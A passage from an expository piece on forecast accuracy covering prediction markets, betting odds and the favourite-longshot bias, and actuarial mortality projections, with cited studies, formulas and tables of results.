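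There are objections to each study. A chief executive who loses a fortune in shares may still have made money overall. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and their counterparts at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had taken out about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively in cash bonuses and share sales since 2000. Their exposure was therefore much smaller than the final share losses suggest. They might also have understood the risks and taken them anyway, because shareholders gained from the good years and lenders bore part of the losses in the bad ones. As for the managers, people buy houses to live in, and those with rising bonuses can afford bigger ones. The comparison with other well-paid professionals only partly answers this, since the managers' pay may have risen faster.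 The studies also report averages, so some people in the industry may still have known exactly what they were selling.

Even so, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who saw the crisis coming were its main cause. Most of these managers stood to lose their own money if they were wrong about house prices, and they were wrong anyway. Many buyers, lenders and bankers made the same mistake, and a larger personal stake does little to expose an error that so many people share.

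### Play money against real money

Prediction markets offer a more direct comparison, because some use real money and others play money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared the two over 208 American football games in autumn 2003. On TradeSports, traders staked their own money, and trades averaged about $7,500 per contract. NewsFutures gave its traders free play money, though the richest could use it to bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result, but Wolfers had taken the other side. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the two had bet a bottle of French wine against a Californian one.

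TradeSports and NewsFutures were about equally accurate. Teams that TradeSports favoured had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of their games, and for NewsFutures the figures were 65.6 and 66.8%. Both markets had a Brier score of about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%. Siemroth notes that the two sets of prices placed sixth and eighth among almost 2,000 entrants in a forecasting contest. However, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for real money, because the standard error that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues report for the difference in typical error between the markets is about as large as either market's lead over the forecaster who always says 50%.

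Play-money traders could also have looked up a bookmaker's odds, so real-money betting may have contributed to their accuracy. But each market seems to have contained some information that the other lacked. In theory, a trader who used NewsFutures prices to decide what to buy or sell on TradeSports would have earned 4.8%, and one who used TradeSports prices to trade on NewsFutures would have earned 8.0%. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that real money gives people more reason to search for information, while play money gives more weight to good forecasters, and that these two effects cancelled out. Traders could only become rich on NewsFutures by having been right before, whereas bettors on TradeSports could bring in money from elsewhere.

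In a later comparison, *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found real-money markets significantly more accurate than play-money markets for non-sports events. One plausible reason is that newspapers and bookmakers publish most of what there is to know about a football game, while traders betting on other events can gain more by finding things out for themselves. If so, play money is least adequate for questions on which little has been published, and a forecast would be most useful for those questions.

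### Scoring and selecting forecasters

Forecasts can also be combined without a market. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models for thousands of sporting events and films, and found that the markets' advantage was small.

Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran the stronger test. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers either to a market or to polls, in which people stated probabilities and competed for a better Brier score. Over two seasons and 261 geopolitical questions, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. The polls were more accurate than the market when the researchers put forecasters in teams, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for being too cautious. Neither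 group staked its own money, so the experiment compares ways of pooling opinions and doesn't test the effect of real stakes. It does show that feedback and weighting can make up for the lack of a market price.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether accuracy depends more on how forecasts are collected or on who makes them. Markets and team polls were statistically tied, but small groups of forecasters picked for their past accuracy outperformed much larger crowds under either method. Schaak et al. found something similar when they asked several groups to predict how willing farmers were to take risks. Neither a prize for the best prediction nor payments for accuracy to randomly chosen participants improved the predictions significantly, but accuracy differed between groups, with experimental economists the most accurate.

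For questions that come up often, a good record is at least as useful a guide to accuracy as a large stake. Atanasov and colleagues could rank people because hundreds of questions had answers within months. Forecasters have no track record on events expected once in a century, so we can't pick the best ones this way.

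## Betting odds and the favourite-longshot bias

Matches and races finish every day, so anyone with a long list of odds and results can compare them. The usual method is to sort past bets into groups by implied probability and count how many in each group won. Data Golf, a golf-forecasting business that bets on its own forecasts, did this for 27,150 football matches from 2012 to 2020, using odds from the bookmaker Pinnacle. The roughly 4,000 bets at the longest odds had an average implied probability of 3.91%, but only 2.63% of them won.

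The gap is only 1.28 percentage points, but someone who paid 3.91p for each chance to collect £1 would have got back 2.63p on average, losing about 33% of the money. Tests of odds therefore report both the gap in percentage points for each group, which measures how good the odds were as forecasts, and the return, which measures what the gap cost bettors.

Luck makes both figures uncertain, especially at long odds. About 105 of those 4,000 bets won, and chance could easily have made the number 20 higher or lower. If the true chance of winning had been one in 10,000, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that none of the 4,000 bets won.

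### Pools, bookmakers and exchanges

A record of odds tests the judgement of whoever set them. In pari-mutuel betting, the usual system at American racetracks, bettors set the odds through the amounts they bet. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain that winners receive a proportional share of all the money bet, so nobody knows the odds until betting has closed. Suppose bettors put $10,000 into a pool and the track keeps $2,000. If $4,000 is on the favourite and it wins, each winning dollar gets $2 back. If $100 is on an outsider and it wins, each dollar gets $80. The track earns $2,000 whichever horse wins.

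A bookmaker offering fixed odds must honour them on every bet it has accepted, so it can lose money if it sets them badly. On an exchange or a prediction market, some traders post offers and others accept them.

### How well odds predict

In *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (2026), Karl Whelan, an economist at University College Dublin, compared bookmakers' odds with football teams' Elo ratings. These ratings, first developed for chess players, rise after a win and fall after a defeat. Whelan used results from 11 European countries, with average odds for 151,254 matches since 2005. The ratings explained 9.1% of the variation in match results and the odds explained 12.1%. Adding the ratings to the odds explained only 0.03 percentage points more than the odds alone. Bookmakers had apparently already used the information in past results, along with other information such as injuries.

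Bookmakers also adjusted well to a situation for which they had almost no data. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, playing at home was worth about a quarter of a goal. When football resumed in empty stadiums, bookmakers' handicaps implied that this advantage had halved. Once enough matches had been played to measure it, the estimate proved almost exactly right. This is impressive, but bookmakers were adjusting a quantity they had measured for decades, and new results came in every week.

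Betting odds become more accurate as a match approaches. In three seasons of English Premier League football and NBA basketball, Whelan found that the odds were still improving slightly as forecasts in the final hour, though they already contained most of the useful information a day or two earlier.

### Longshots lose more

Betting odds separate likely winners from unlikely ones well, but they tend to overstate the chances of longshots. Richard Griffith reported in 1949 that horses at short odds won about as often as their odds implied, while horses at long odds won less often. Economists have since found this pattern, called the favourite-longshot bias, in most of the betting markets they have examined.

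The best-known figures come from Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), who calculated in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* what different betting strategies would have lost on American horse races between 1992 and 2001. Backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and backing horses at 100/1 or longer, where a $1 stake wins at least $100, lost about 61%.

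Snowberg and Wolfers's roughly 5.6 million observations are individual horses' starts, not "over 5 million horse races" as Data Golf describes them. The starts come from 678,729 races, about eight per race. Only one horse can win each race, so the data contain far fewer than 5.6 million independent results, but several hundred thousand races are still more than enough to establish the pattern. Snowberg and Wolfers also found it in Australia and Britain, and its size has hardly changed since Griffith's time. As exceptions, they cite two studies that found no bias in Hong Kong, the later of which also covered Japan.

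In Snowberg and Wolfers's data, even bets on extreme favourites lost money on average, because the track's share of the stakes was larger than the advantage the bias gave favourites. A bettor who knows about the bias can lose less by avoiding outsiders, but has no financial reason to keep betting on favourites until the odds are accurate.

Fixed odds show the same pattern. Whelan sorted 453,765 football bets and 262,638 tennis bets into 20 groups each, and in both sports the payout per euro fell as the odds lengthened. His charts show the bias in golf, ice hockey and American football too, but not in NBA basketball or Major League Baseball.

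### Love of risk or misjudged chances

Take a horse that wins one race in 250 and pays 100/1. A $1 bet on it returns about 40 cents on average, but people still make the bet. They may think its chance is about one in 100. Or they may know the true chance and accept the loss because they enjoy the possibility of a big win. Snowberg and Wolfers write the two explanations as conditions that the odds must satisfy when bettors are indifferent between horses:

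love of risk: p × U(odds) is the same for every horse

misperception: π(p) × (odds + 1) is the same for every horse

Here p is the horse's true chance of winning, U is the value bettors place on winning at those odds, and π(p) is the chance they think the horse has. Researchers can fit the odds on winners exactly by choosing either U or π, so they cannot tell from these odds which explanation is right.

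Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to more complicated bets. An exacta names the first two horses in order, a quinella names the first two in either order, and a trifecta names the first three in order. Bets on horses at odds between 4/1 and 9/1 all lose about 18%. If bettors misjudge each horse's chance in turn, an exacta on a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse should lose about the same whichever is named first. If they pay extra for risk, they should accept a worse return when the 9/1 horse is named first, because that exacta has longer odds.

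| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misperception | Misperception closer to actual price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% of bets |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% of bets |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% of bets |

They also used each theory to predict which of the first two horses had won, given the exacta and quinella payouts. When a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse filled the first two places, the exacta paid 39/1 on average if the 4/1 horse won and 44/1 if the other did, and the quinella paid 20/1. Under the love-of-risk theory, the true chance of winning a 39/1 bet is far lower than the odds imply. The theory therefore wrongly implies that the 4/1 horse had less than an even chance of having beaten the 9/1 horse. Over 60,288 finishes, its predictions were negatively correlated with the results,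 while the misperception theory's were positively correlated.

This is good evidence against love of risk, but the case for the rival theory depends on the narrow assumption that bettors judge an exacta in steps, first estimating the chance that one horse wins and then the chance that the other comes second. If they judged the whole bet as a single chance, both theories would predict the same prices. Neither theory fits well at very long odds, and an average error of 57% on trifectas leaves much unexplained. Snowberg and Wolfers also accept that π may describe a taste for certain kinds of gamble, in which case "misperception" is the wrong word.

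A pool can be biased even if bettors are right on average and do not enjoy risk. The economist Mukhtar Ali showed this in 1977 for bettors who disagree. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance, bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, everyone stakes the same amount, and the track takes nothing. At a price of 80%, only half the money would be on the favourite, which would make the pool's price 50%. The price settles at 75%, where it equals the share of money on the favourite. The outsider's price is then 25%, though its chance is 20%.

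### Why a bookmaker would shorten long odds

These explanations work less well for fixed odds. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, points out that if bookmakers compete and do not mind risk, bettors' tastes and mistakes do not affect the odds. A bookmaker that offered poor odds on outsiders because customers liked betting on them would lose those customers to a rival with slightly better odds. Something about the bookmakers must therefore explain the poor odds on outsiders.

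In the early 1990s the economist Hyun Song Shin proposed that bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves from insiders. In a simplified example, £2 of every £100 staked on a race comes from people who already know the winner, and other bettors divide the remaining £98 in line with the horses' true chances. When a horse with a 50% chance wins, the bookmaker pays out on £51 of bets, so it can break even at decimal odds of 1.96, close to the fair 2.00. When a horse with a 1% chance wins, the bookmaker pays out on £2.98, about two-thirds of which is insiders' money, so its break-even odds are only 33.6, far below the fair 100. Ordinary bettors lose an average of 2% of their stakes on the first horse and 66% on the second.

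Inside information is plausible in horse racing, where stable staff know things the public does not. Whelan doubts that it explains the odds on major team sports, where the press constantly reports on the players. Shin's model also has a single bookmaker, while online betting has many.

Whelan's 2023 model instead assumes competing bookmakers who dislike large swings in profit. Suppose the home side has an 80% chance, bettors' estimates run evenly from 70% to 90%, and the bookmaker keeps 5%. Bettors will back the home side only if they put its chance above about 84%, and the away side only if they put the home side's chance below about 79%. So 29% of the public bet on the favourite and 44% on the longshot, and the bookmaker loses heavily whenever the longshot wins. To make the same profit whatever the result, it would have to shorten the longshot's odds from 5.00 to 4.00 and lengthen the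 favourite's from 1.25 to 1.33, before taking its margin. Whelan calculates that bookmakers with an ordinary dislike of risk would go almost that far. But a large bookmaker spreads its risk over thousands of matches, whose results mostly cancel out, so it has much less reason to give up profit to make its return on each one steadier.

In his 2026 lecture, Whelan relies on market power instead. His bookmaker has no rivals and knows the true chance p, while bettors' estimates are up to d too high or too low. With costs of c per pound staked, the bookmaker sets odds so that:

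average payout per £1 = √((1 − c) × p / (p + d))

If costs are 2% and d is six percentage points, the value that fits his football data, a bet with an 80% chance of winning pays back an average of 95p per £1 staked, and a bet with a 5% chance pays back 67p. This is because someone who thinks a 5% chance is 11% will accept very poor odds, while someone who thinks an 80% chance is 86% will accept only slightly poor ones.

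In the 2023 model the bias survives competition, but according to the lecture it can last only where competition is weak. The absence of bias in basketball and baseball supports the lecture's view, if Whelan is right that American bookmakers compete hardest on the sports that bring customers back every night. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* also supports it, reporting a strong bias in 150,000 bets on home wins, draws and away wins, but none in the very competitive market for Asian handicap bets on the same matches. However, a handicap gives the weaker team a head start in goals, which brings the two sides' chances closer together and leaves few longshots to test.

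Data Golf rejects the word "bias". If one golfer in a match has a 99% chance of winning and a bookmaker raises both golfers' prices by 5%, it would charge £1.04 for a bet on the favourite that could pay only £1. The bookmaker therefore has to add a proportionally larger margin to the longshot's price, and the simplest way is to add the same number of points to each price. If the true chances are 80% and 20%, prices of 81% and 21% cost the favourite's backers 1.2% and the longshot's backers 4.8%. Returns fall as the odds lengthen, but the midpoint between the favourite's price of 81% and the 79% implied by the longshot's price is still 80%.

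Pinnacle's football odds fit this account well, with an average margin of about 0.9 points on each result. Racetrack pools fit it less well, because the track takes the same percentage whichever horse wins, so unequal returns must come from how bettors divide their money. The account also cannot explain a market in which bets on favourites make a profit, as Data Golf acknowledges, because a margin on every price would make every group of bets lose.

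### What the explanation changes

Anyone who wants a probability from the odds has to remove the margin, and each explanation removes it differently. Simple division by the overround assumes that all bets lose the same percentage. Data Golf's account suggests subtracting the same number of points from each implied probability. Under Shin's model, the conversion is:

p = (√(z² + 4(1 − z) × q² / S) − z) / (2(1 − z))

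Here q is the implied probability, S is the sum of the implied probabilities, and z is the insiders' share of the betting, chosen so that the chances add up to 100%. Snowberg and Wolfers's misperception theory means reversing the bettors' mistake. Their racing data fit a curve on which the perceived chance is exp(−(−ln p)^0.928), so that a true 1% looks like about 1.6%. These are the four conversions for a football match with a very strong favourite:

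| Result | Decimal odds | Simple division | Equal points | Shin's insiders | Racetrack misperception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home win | 1.10 | 86.8% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Draw | 10.00 | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Away win | 26.00 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The last column assumes that football bettors misjudge chances exactly as American racegoers did, which nobody has shown. The choice of method hardly matters for the favourite. For the away win, simple division gives a chance 1.6 times as high as subtracting equal points does. It implies an average loss on that bet of about 4.5p per pound staked, but the loss would be 41p if the true chance is 2.3%.

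Whelan found that simple division overstated longshots' chances and understated favourites' in his football and tennis data. The better conversions give fairly similar figures for this match, so an outsider who picks the wrong explanation of the bias still gets a usable estimate. Outsiders can rely less on such agreement when an event has a one-in-1,000 chance, because even a fraction of a percentage point of margin can be larger than the chance itself.

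### Whether bookmakers want calibrated odds

In most of these accounts, the bookmaker knows the true chance and chooses to quote something else. In *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets*, the economist Steven Levitt (2004) argued that American bookmakers make much of their money this way. He said they predict games better than their customers do, set a price they seldom change, and take large positions on the result. The textbook bookmaker instead tries to earn the same profit whatever happens.

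Suppose bettors like to back popular teams. In a game between a popular team and another, the bookmaker sets a handicap and returns £1.91 for each winning pound on either team. With a fair handicap, it earns 4.5p per pound on average. If it makes the handicap slightly harsher, so that the popular team beats it only 48% of the time, and two-thirds of the money still goes on that team, it earns 5.8p. A bettor who always backs the other team wins 52% of the time but still loses 0.7p per pound. *How Do Markets Function* (Levitt 2003), an earlier version of the work, likewise found little evidence that any bettors could systematically beat the bookmakers, even though the prices were distorted.

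The distortion is limited, because a handicap that gave the other side a 53% chance would let skilled bettors make a profit. Bookmakers can distort the odds further by refusing those bettors' money. British law allows this, and the Gambling Commission has collected data from the largest online firms. In *Commercial restrictions by betting operators*, Rhodes (2025) wrote as the regulator's chief executive that firms may act in their commercial interests and manage their liabilities. The Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* reports that firms restricted 643,779 accounts in 2024, or 4.31% of about 15 million active accounts, for reasons other than checks on money laundering or customers' finances. The most common restriction was a limit on stakes, applied to 62% of the restricted accounts (SBC News, 2025).

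The law firm Wiggin notes that 46.78% of restricted accounts were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. Together, these figures imply that bookmakers restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and about 3% of the others. Lifetime profit is a crude measure of skill because it includes anyone who won one bet and stopped, so the share of skilled customers who face limits is probably higher than 8%. InGame reports that the Massachusetts regulator has begun collecting similar data, and that BetMGM said it limits about 1% of its accounts there.

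These limits weaken open competition, because the people best able to correct a price can bet very little on it, but some pressure to be accurate remains. Whelan describes how bookmakers accept only small bets when they first post odds, see which side informed customers take, and adjust the price before they raise the limits. Pinnacle accepts large bets and changes its prices in response. Data Golf found that other bookmakers' golf prices added no predictive power to Pinnacle's final price. A bookmaker that turns away skilled customers can still learn their views from the odds of one that accepts them.

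An error of the same size in estimating a probability costs a bookmaker more at long odds. In one of Whelan's examples, a favourite has a 60% chance of winning. A bookmaker that thinks the chance is 70% will offer 3.33 on the outsider, when the fair odds are 2.50, and pay winners 33% too much. A bookmaker that thinks it is 50% will offer 2.00 on the favourite, when the fair odds are 1.67, and pay winners 20% too much. A bookmaker that is unsure of its estimate therefore has a reason to shorten its odds on outsiders.

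### Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets have no bookmaker to shade the odds or close accounts, so they show whether the bias persists without one. Kalshi, which opened in 2021, was the first such market with a federal licence in the United States. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined 46,282 of its contracts up to April 2025, on subjects such as inflation, the weather and the Oscars. They recorded up to 11 daily prices for each contract, a total of 313,972 prices, counting both sides of every trade.

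Kalshi's prices were informative, and their average error shrank as the closing date approached. But people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average after fees, while those who bought contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. A small gap between price and probability can cause a large percentage loss on a cheap contract. For example, a five-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average. Since favourites were profitable even after fees, Data Golf's even margin cannot fully explain the pattern.

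Every trade has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. Makers lost 10% on the average contract and takers lost 31%. (Before fees, one trader's loss is another's gain, but both averages can be negative because they count a cheap contract as much as an expensive one.) Makers also did badly on cheap contracts, so accepting someone else's price does not fully explain the loss. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances.

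Larger stakes did not reduce the bias. When the researchers sorted contracts by average trade size, the bias was strongest in the fifth with the largest trades. The bias also appeared at every level of trading volume. It was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, possibly because the traders had become more sophisticated.

Polymarket, a larger market, gives a less tidy answer. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Their result for purchases below 10 cents depends on how they count:

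| How purchases below 10 cents count | Average return | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every dollar equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every contract equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Longshots had worse returns in events with many contracts and in the events that attracted the most money. The large loss per dollar could be due to chance, because a few big wins or losses dominate the total. Favourites priced at 90 cents or more made a small profit under every method.

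When every token counts equally, longshots won only 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and they attracted only 1.2% of the money. Returns varied more by subject. Purchases below 10 cents lost 46% per dollar in politics and 13% in cryptocurrency. In sport they gained 18%, but the range, from −75% to +111%, is too wide to support a conclusion. The losses also appeared among experienced traders and in markets without fees, so neither inexperience nor fees can fully explain them.

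Part of the bias may come from how market questions are worded. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026), a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". The professional traders who take the other side earn enough from this to cover their losses to better-informed traders.

The bias also depends on when bets are made, though findings differ on the direction. Whelan found that longshot bets made late in a match on Betfair, a British betting exchange, lost heavily, even for people who had posted the offers themselves. Bürgi and colleagues cite an earlier study of the exchange InTrade, which found longshots overpriced long before settlement and accurately priced close to it. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that calibration in sports prediction markets changes as settlement approaches, but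 does not steadily improve or worsen. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cautions that a market can forecast better than opinion polls and still have poorly calibrated prices for unlikely events.

A calibrated price can still differ from traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski considered a market in which everyone stakes all they have on the side they prefer. If the price of "yes" settles at 10 cents, a tenth of the money is on "yes" and nine-tenths on "no". "Yes" buyers may put the chance anywhere from 10% to 100%, and "no" buyers anywhere from 0% to 10%, so the average belief could be as low as 1% or as high as 19%. Later work cited by Bürgi and colleagues found that the price equals the average belief if opinions are spread symmetrically and traders limit their stakes because the value they place on a further dollar is inversely proportional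 to their wealth.

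## Actuaries' mortality tables and longevity projections

An insurer that promises a 65-year-old an income for life may not know for thirty years whether it charged enough, whereas a bookmaker knows who won a match within hours of taking the last bet. The actuaries who price such promises estimate current death rates at each age and project how those rates will change over the coming decades. Their estimates of current rates are accurate, but their projections have often been wrong by years of life, even though they use much the same data for both.

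### Death rates now

A mortality rate is the share of a group that dies within a year. If 100 of every 1,000 men aged 85 die before they turn 86, the rate is 10%. A mortality table lists the rate at every age for a particular group, and life expectancies like the 21.6 years in Putnam's case come from such tables. British insurers and pension schemes can get tables from the Continuous Mortality Investigation, or CMI, a not-for-profit company that belongs to the actuaries' professional body and is funded by subscriptions from commercial users.

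Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 people whose true death rate is 1% a year. It should expect 1,000 deaths a year, and if the number varies only by chance, it will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. Five years of claims are enough to estimate the rate to within about 3% of its true value.

This reasoning assumes that deaths are independent, which they are not in an epidemic. CMI puts the age-adjusted death rate in England and Wales in 2020 at about 10% above its 2015–2019 average. But insurers knew about the extra deaths within months, and those selling short policies could charge their next customers more, which made an accurate forecast less important to them.

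Deaths and population are harder to count accurately among the very old. Stephen Goss and four colleagues at the Social Security Administration, which runs the American state pension, use records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. They explain in *Accuracy of Mortality Projections in Trustees Reports* (2015) that Medicare requires proof of age and supplies both the number of deaths and the number of people at risk. A widely used research database, which takes deaths from state records and population from the census, shows life expectancy at 65 rising by 0.4 years more between 1982 and 2010 than the Medicare records do. Careful counts of the past can therefore differ by months, but the errors in projections are much larger.

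### How actuaries project

A 65-year-old's chance of dying at 85 depends on the death rate among 85-year-olds in twenty years. Actuaries start from a base table of current rates and assume a yearly percentage fall, which they call a mortality improvement. If the rate at 85 is 10% today, an improvement of 1% a year would bring it down to 8.2% in twenty years, and an improvement of 2% a year to 6.7%.

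A country's published life expectancy is usually a period figure, which shows how long people would live if this year's death rates never changed. An annuity provider pays its customers an income until they die, so it needs a cohort figure, which includes projected improvements in death rates. CMI calls cohort life expectancy subjective because it depends on the actuary's assumptions about the future.

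The simplest assumption is that past improvements will continue, but it is not obvious how to measure them. Wilmoth (2005), in *Overview and Discussion of the Social Security Mortality Projections*, compared two ways of calculating the average yearly fall in death rates among Americans aged 65 and over between 1950 and 2000. A line fitted through all the years gave 0.98%, and a line joining the first year to the last gave 0.84%. Projecting the lower rate instead of the higher one would produce death rates about 7% higher after fifty years.

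The best-known method is the model that the demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992. Grossman and Wilson (2025), in *A Practitioner-Oriented Evaluation of Mortality Forecasting Methods*, write it as:

ln m(x, t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + ε(x, t)

Here m(x, t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term a(x) gives the general pattern of mortality by age, and k(t) is a single index of overall mortality in year t. The term b(x) measures how strongly the rate at age x responds to k(t), and ε(x, t) is what the other terms leave unexplained. Forecasters fit the model to past data, extend k(t) into the future, usually at its average past rate of change, and use it to calculate future death rates.

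If k is 0 today and falls by 1 each year, it will be −20 in twenty years. For an age with a death rate of 10% today and a b of 0.01, the forecast is then 10% × e^(−0.2), or about 8.2%. For a younger age with a rate of 1.5% and a b of 0.02, it is 1.5% × e^(−0.4), or about 1.0%.

The model needs few assumptions, but it cannot allow for a generation that is unusually healthy or unhealthy all its life. Britons born between 1925 and 1945 have had faster improvements than those born before or after them, and nobody knows why. An alternative, the age-period-cohort model, replaces b(x) × k(t) with k(t) alone and adds a term for the year of birth:

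ln m(x, t) = a(x) + k(t) + g(t − x)

Other forecasters adjust past trends by judgement. The Trustees of the American Social Security system publish projections for the next 75 years. According to Wilmoth, in their 2003 report they assumed a separate rate of decline for each of seven groups of causes of death, in five age groups and both sexes, 70 rates in all. With this method, the overall improvement slows even if each rate stays constant. If half of all deaths come from a cause that declines by 2% a year and half from one that doesn't decline, total deaths fall by 1% in the first year. After fifty years, the second cause accounts for almost three-quarters of deaths, and the total falls by only about 0.5% a year.

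### How large the errors have been

Waldron (2005), in *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections*, compared the Trustees' past forecasts of life expectancy in 2000 with the outcome. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) did the same for official projections since 1971. Grossman and Wilson tested nine forecasting methods, and three averages of them, on Australian data. They based each forecast only on figures from 1921 up to a starting year (1950, 1960, 1970, 1980 or 1990) and compared it with what followed.

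| Forecast of life expectancy at birth | Years ahead | Error for men | Error for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Trustees, 1952 | 48 | 2.6 years too low | 3.9 years too low |
| US Trustees, 1966 | 34 | 3.7 years too low | 3.0 years too low |
| US Trustees, 1974 | 26 | 5.0 years too low | 2.5 years too low |
| US Trustees, 1980 | 20 | 1.2 years too low | 1.8 years too high |
| US Trustees, 1990 | 10 | 1.4 years too low | 0.5 years too high |
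| British official, average since 1971 | 20 | 2.5 years too low | 1.5 years too low |
| Australian test, average | 10 | 1.60 years | 1.20 years |
| Australian test, average | 30 | 3.95 years | 2.55 years |

Grossman and Wilson measured only the size of the errors, so their averages don't show whether the projections were too high or too low. In Britain, earlier projections were generally too low, but those made since 2010 have been too high. Errors of this size can also go unnoticed in population totals if other errors offset them. According to the ONS, projections made from 1975 data had overstated deaths by almost 3 million by 2013, but they had also overstated births by 3 million. The Independent's *A timely statistical reminder that living longer is something to be hoped* reports that statisticians in 1975 expected men's life expectancy in 2010 to be 71, but it was 78.

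Errors grew steadily with time in the Australian test. Grossman and Wilson also fed each method's death rates into a population model with the true numbers of births and migrants to predict the number of deaths. On average, the predicted number was wrong by 1.7% after one year, 8.4% after ten, 12.8% after twenty and 17.7% after thirty.

Life expectancy at 65 matters more to an annuity provider than life expectancy at birth, because most pensioners have already reached 65. The Australian errors at 65 were smaller, averaging 3.16 years for men and 2.21 for women in forecasts made thirty years ahead. But men of 65 had only about 17 years left on average in the years being forecast, so the error for men was nearly a fifth of their remaining life expectancy. An insurer that had promised a pension to a man of 35 could have been wrong by that much about how long it would pay him.

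Most large errors came from assuming that recent trends would continue. Goss and colleagues calculated how fast the death rate fell among Americans aged 65 and over:

| Period | Average fall per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1954–1968 | 0.02% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.86% |
| 1982–1999 | 0.25% |
| 1999–2010 | 1.62% |

Forecasts made soon after 1982 projected that the rapid gains would continue and were too high, especially for women. Forecasts based largely on data from before 2000 were too low. Women's life expectancy at 65 had hardly changed since 1990, so the Trustees' 2007 report projected almost no change for several years, but it actually rose sharply from 2004. The actuaries also work with old data, so a report's figures for the most recent four years or so are projections.

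Experts disagree about why such forecasts go wrong. Waldron cites the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, who blamed extrapolation itself, and an earlier paper by Wilmoth, who blamed extrapolating from too short a period. The American evidence supports Wilmoth. Lee and a colleague applied the Lee-Carter model to long runs of American data ending in 1945 or later, and each forecast of life expectancy in 1998 was within two years of the actual figure. These forecasts tended to be too low, but the Trustees' forecasts had larger errors. The method did worse in Australia, where a standard version using all the data since 1921 was wrong by an average of 4.3 years when forecasting men's life expectancy thirty years ahead.

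One version of the model, which chose its own period of past data, was wrong by 10 years when it forecast Australian men's life expectancy in 2000 starting from 1970. The true figure was 77, and the forecast was almost certainly 67 rather than 87, because men's life expectancy had fallen slightly during the 1960s.

The age-period-cohort model did best for Australian men, with an average error of 1.9 years after thirty years, but nobody could have known in 1970 that it would. Tickle and Booth (2014), in *The Longevity Prospects of Australian Seniors*, reviewed the available methods and confirmed a variant of Lee-Carter as the best choice. In Grossman and Wilson's test, that variant had an average error over thirty years of 1.5 years for men at 65, compared with 0.9 for the age-period-cohort model. Britain's government actuaries found that their own method beat a variant of Lee-Carter because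 it dealt better with the generation born between 1925 and 1945. Testing old forecasts can rule out some poor methods, but choosing a method for the next thirty years still requires judgement.

### The slowdown, the pandemic and the British industry model

Improvements in British death rates slowed sharply just after forecasters had got used to rapid gains. CMI calculates that death rates in England and Wales fell by more than 2% a year for most of the period from 2002 to 2011, but by only about 0.5% a year over the five-year periods ending between 2015 and 2019. The Government Actuary's Department, which advises ministers on pensions, gives several reasons in *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026): the easier gains against heart disease and stroke had already been made, dementia had become more prominent, and pressure on health and social care had probably hindered progress.

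The department writes that after years of underestimates, official assumptions "became too optimistic, even ahead of the COVID-19 pandemic". In the projections based on 2022 data, the ONS lowered its assumed long-term rate of mortality improvement from 1.2% a year to 1.1%, and the ONS (2026) has since published a newer set. Healthcare Management's *ONS lowers life expectancy projections* reports that statisticians now expect girls born in 2023 to live to 90.0 and boys to 86.7, which is 5.5 and 5.6 years less than they expected in 2010. Most of those children will be alive in 2100, so no one can yet say which projection is closer.

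Insurers and pension schemes in Britain mostly discuss future mortality improvements in terms of the CMI model. The model estimates current improvements from ONS data on the general population and blends them gradually into a long-term rate that the user chooses. CMI illustrates its results with a rate of 1.5% a year because many users choose it. In *Older people now expected to live longer than previously predicted* (Hunt, 2026), an actuary at the reinsurer Pacific Life Re calls the model's projections the industry standard and notes that changes to them affect prices, liabilities and capital requirements.

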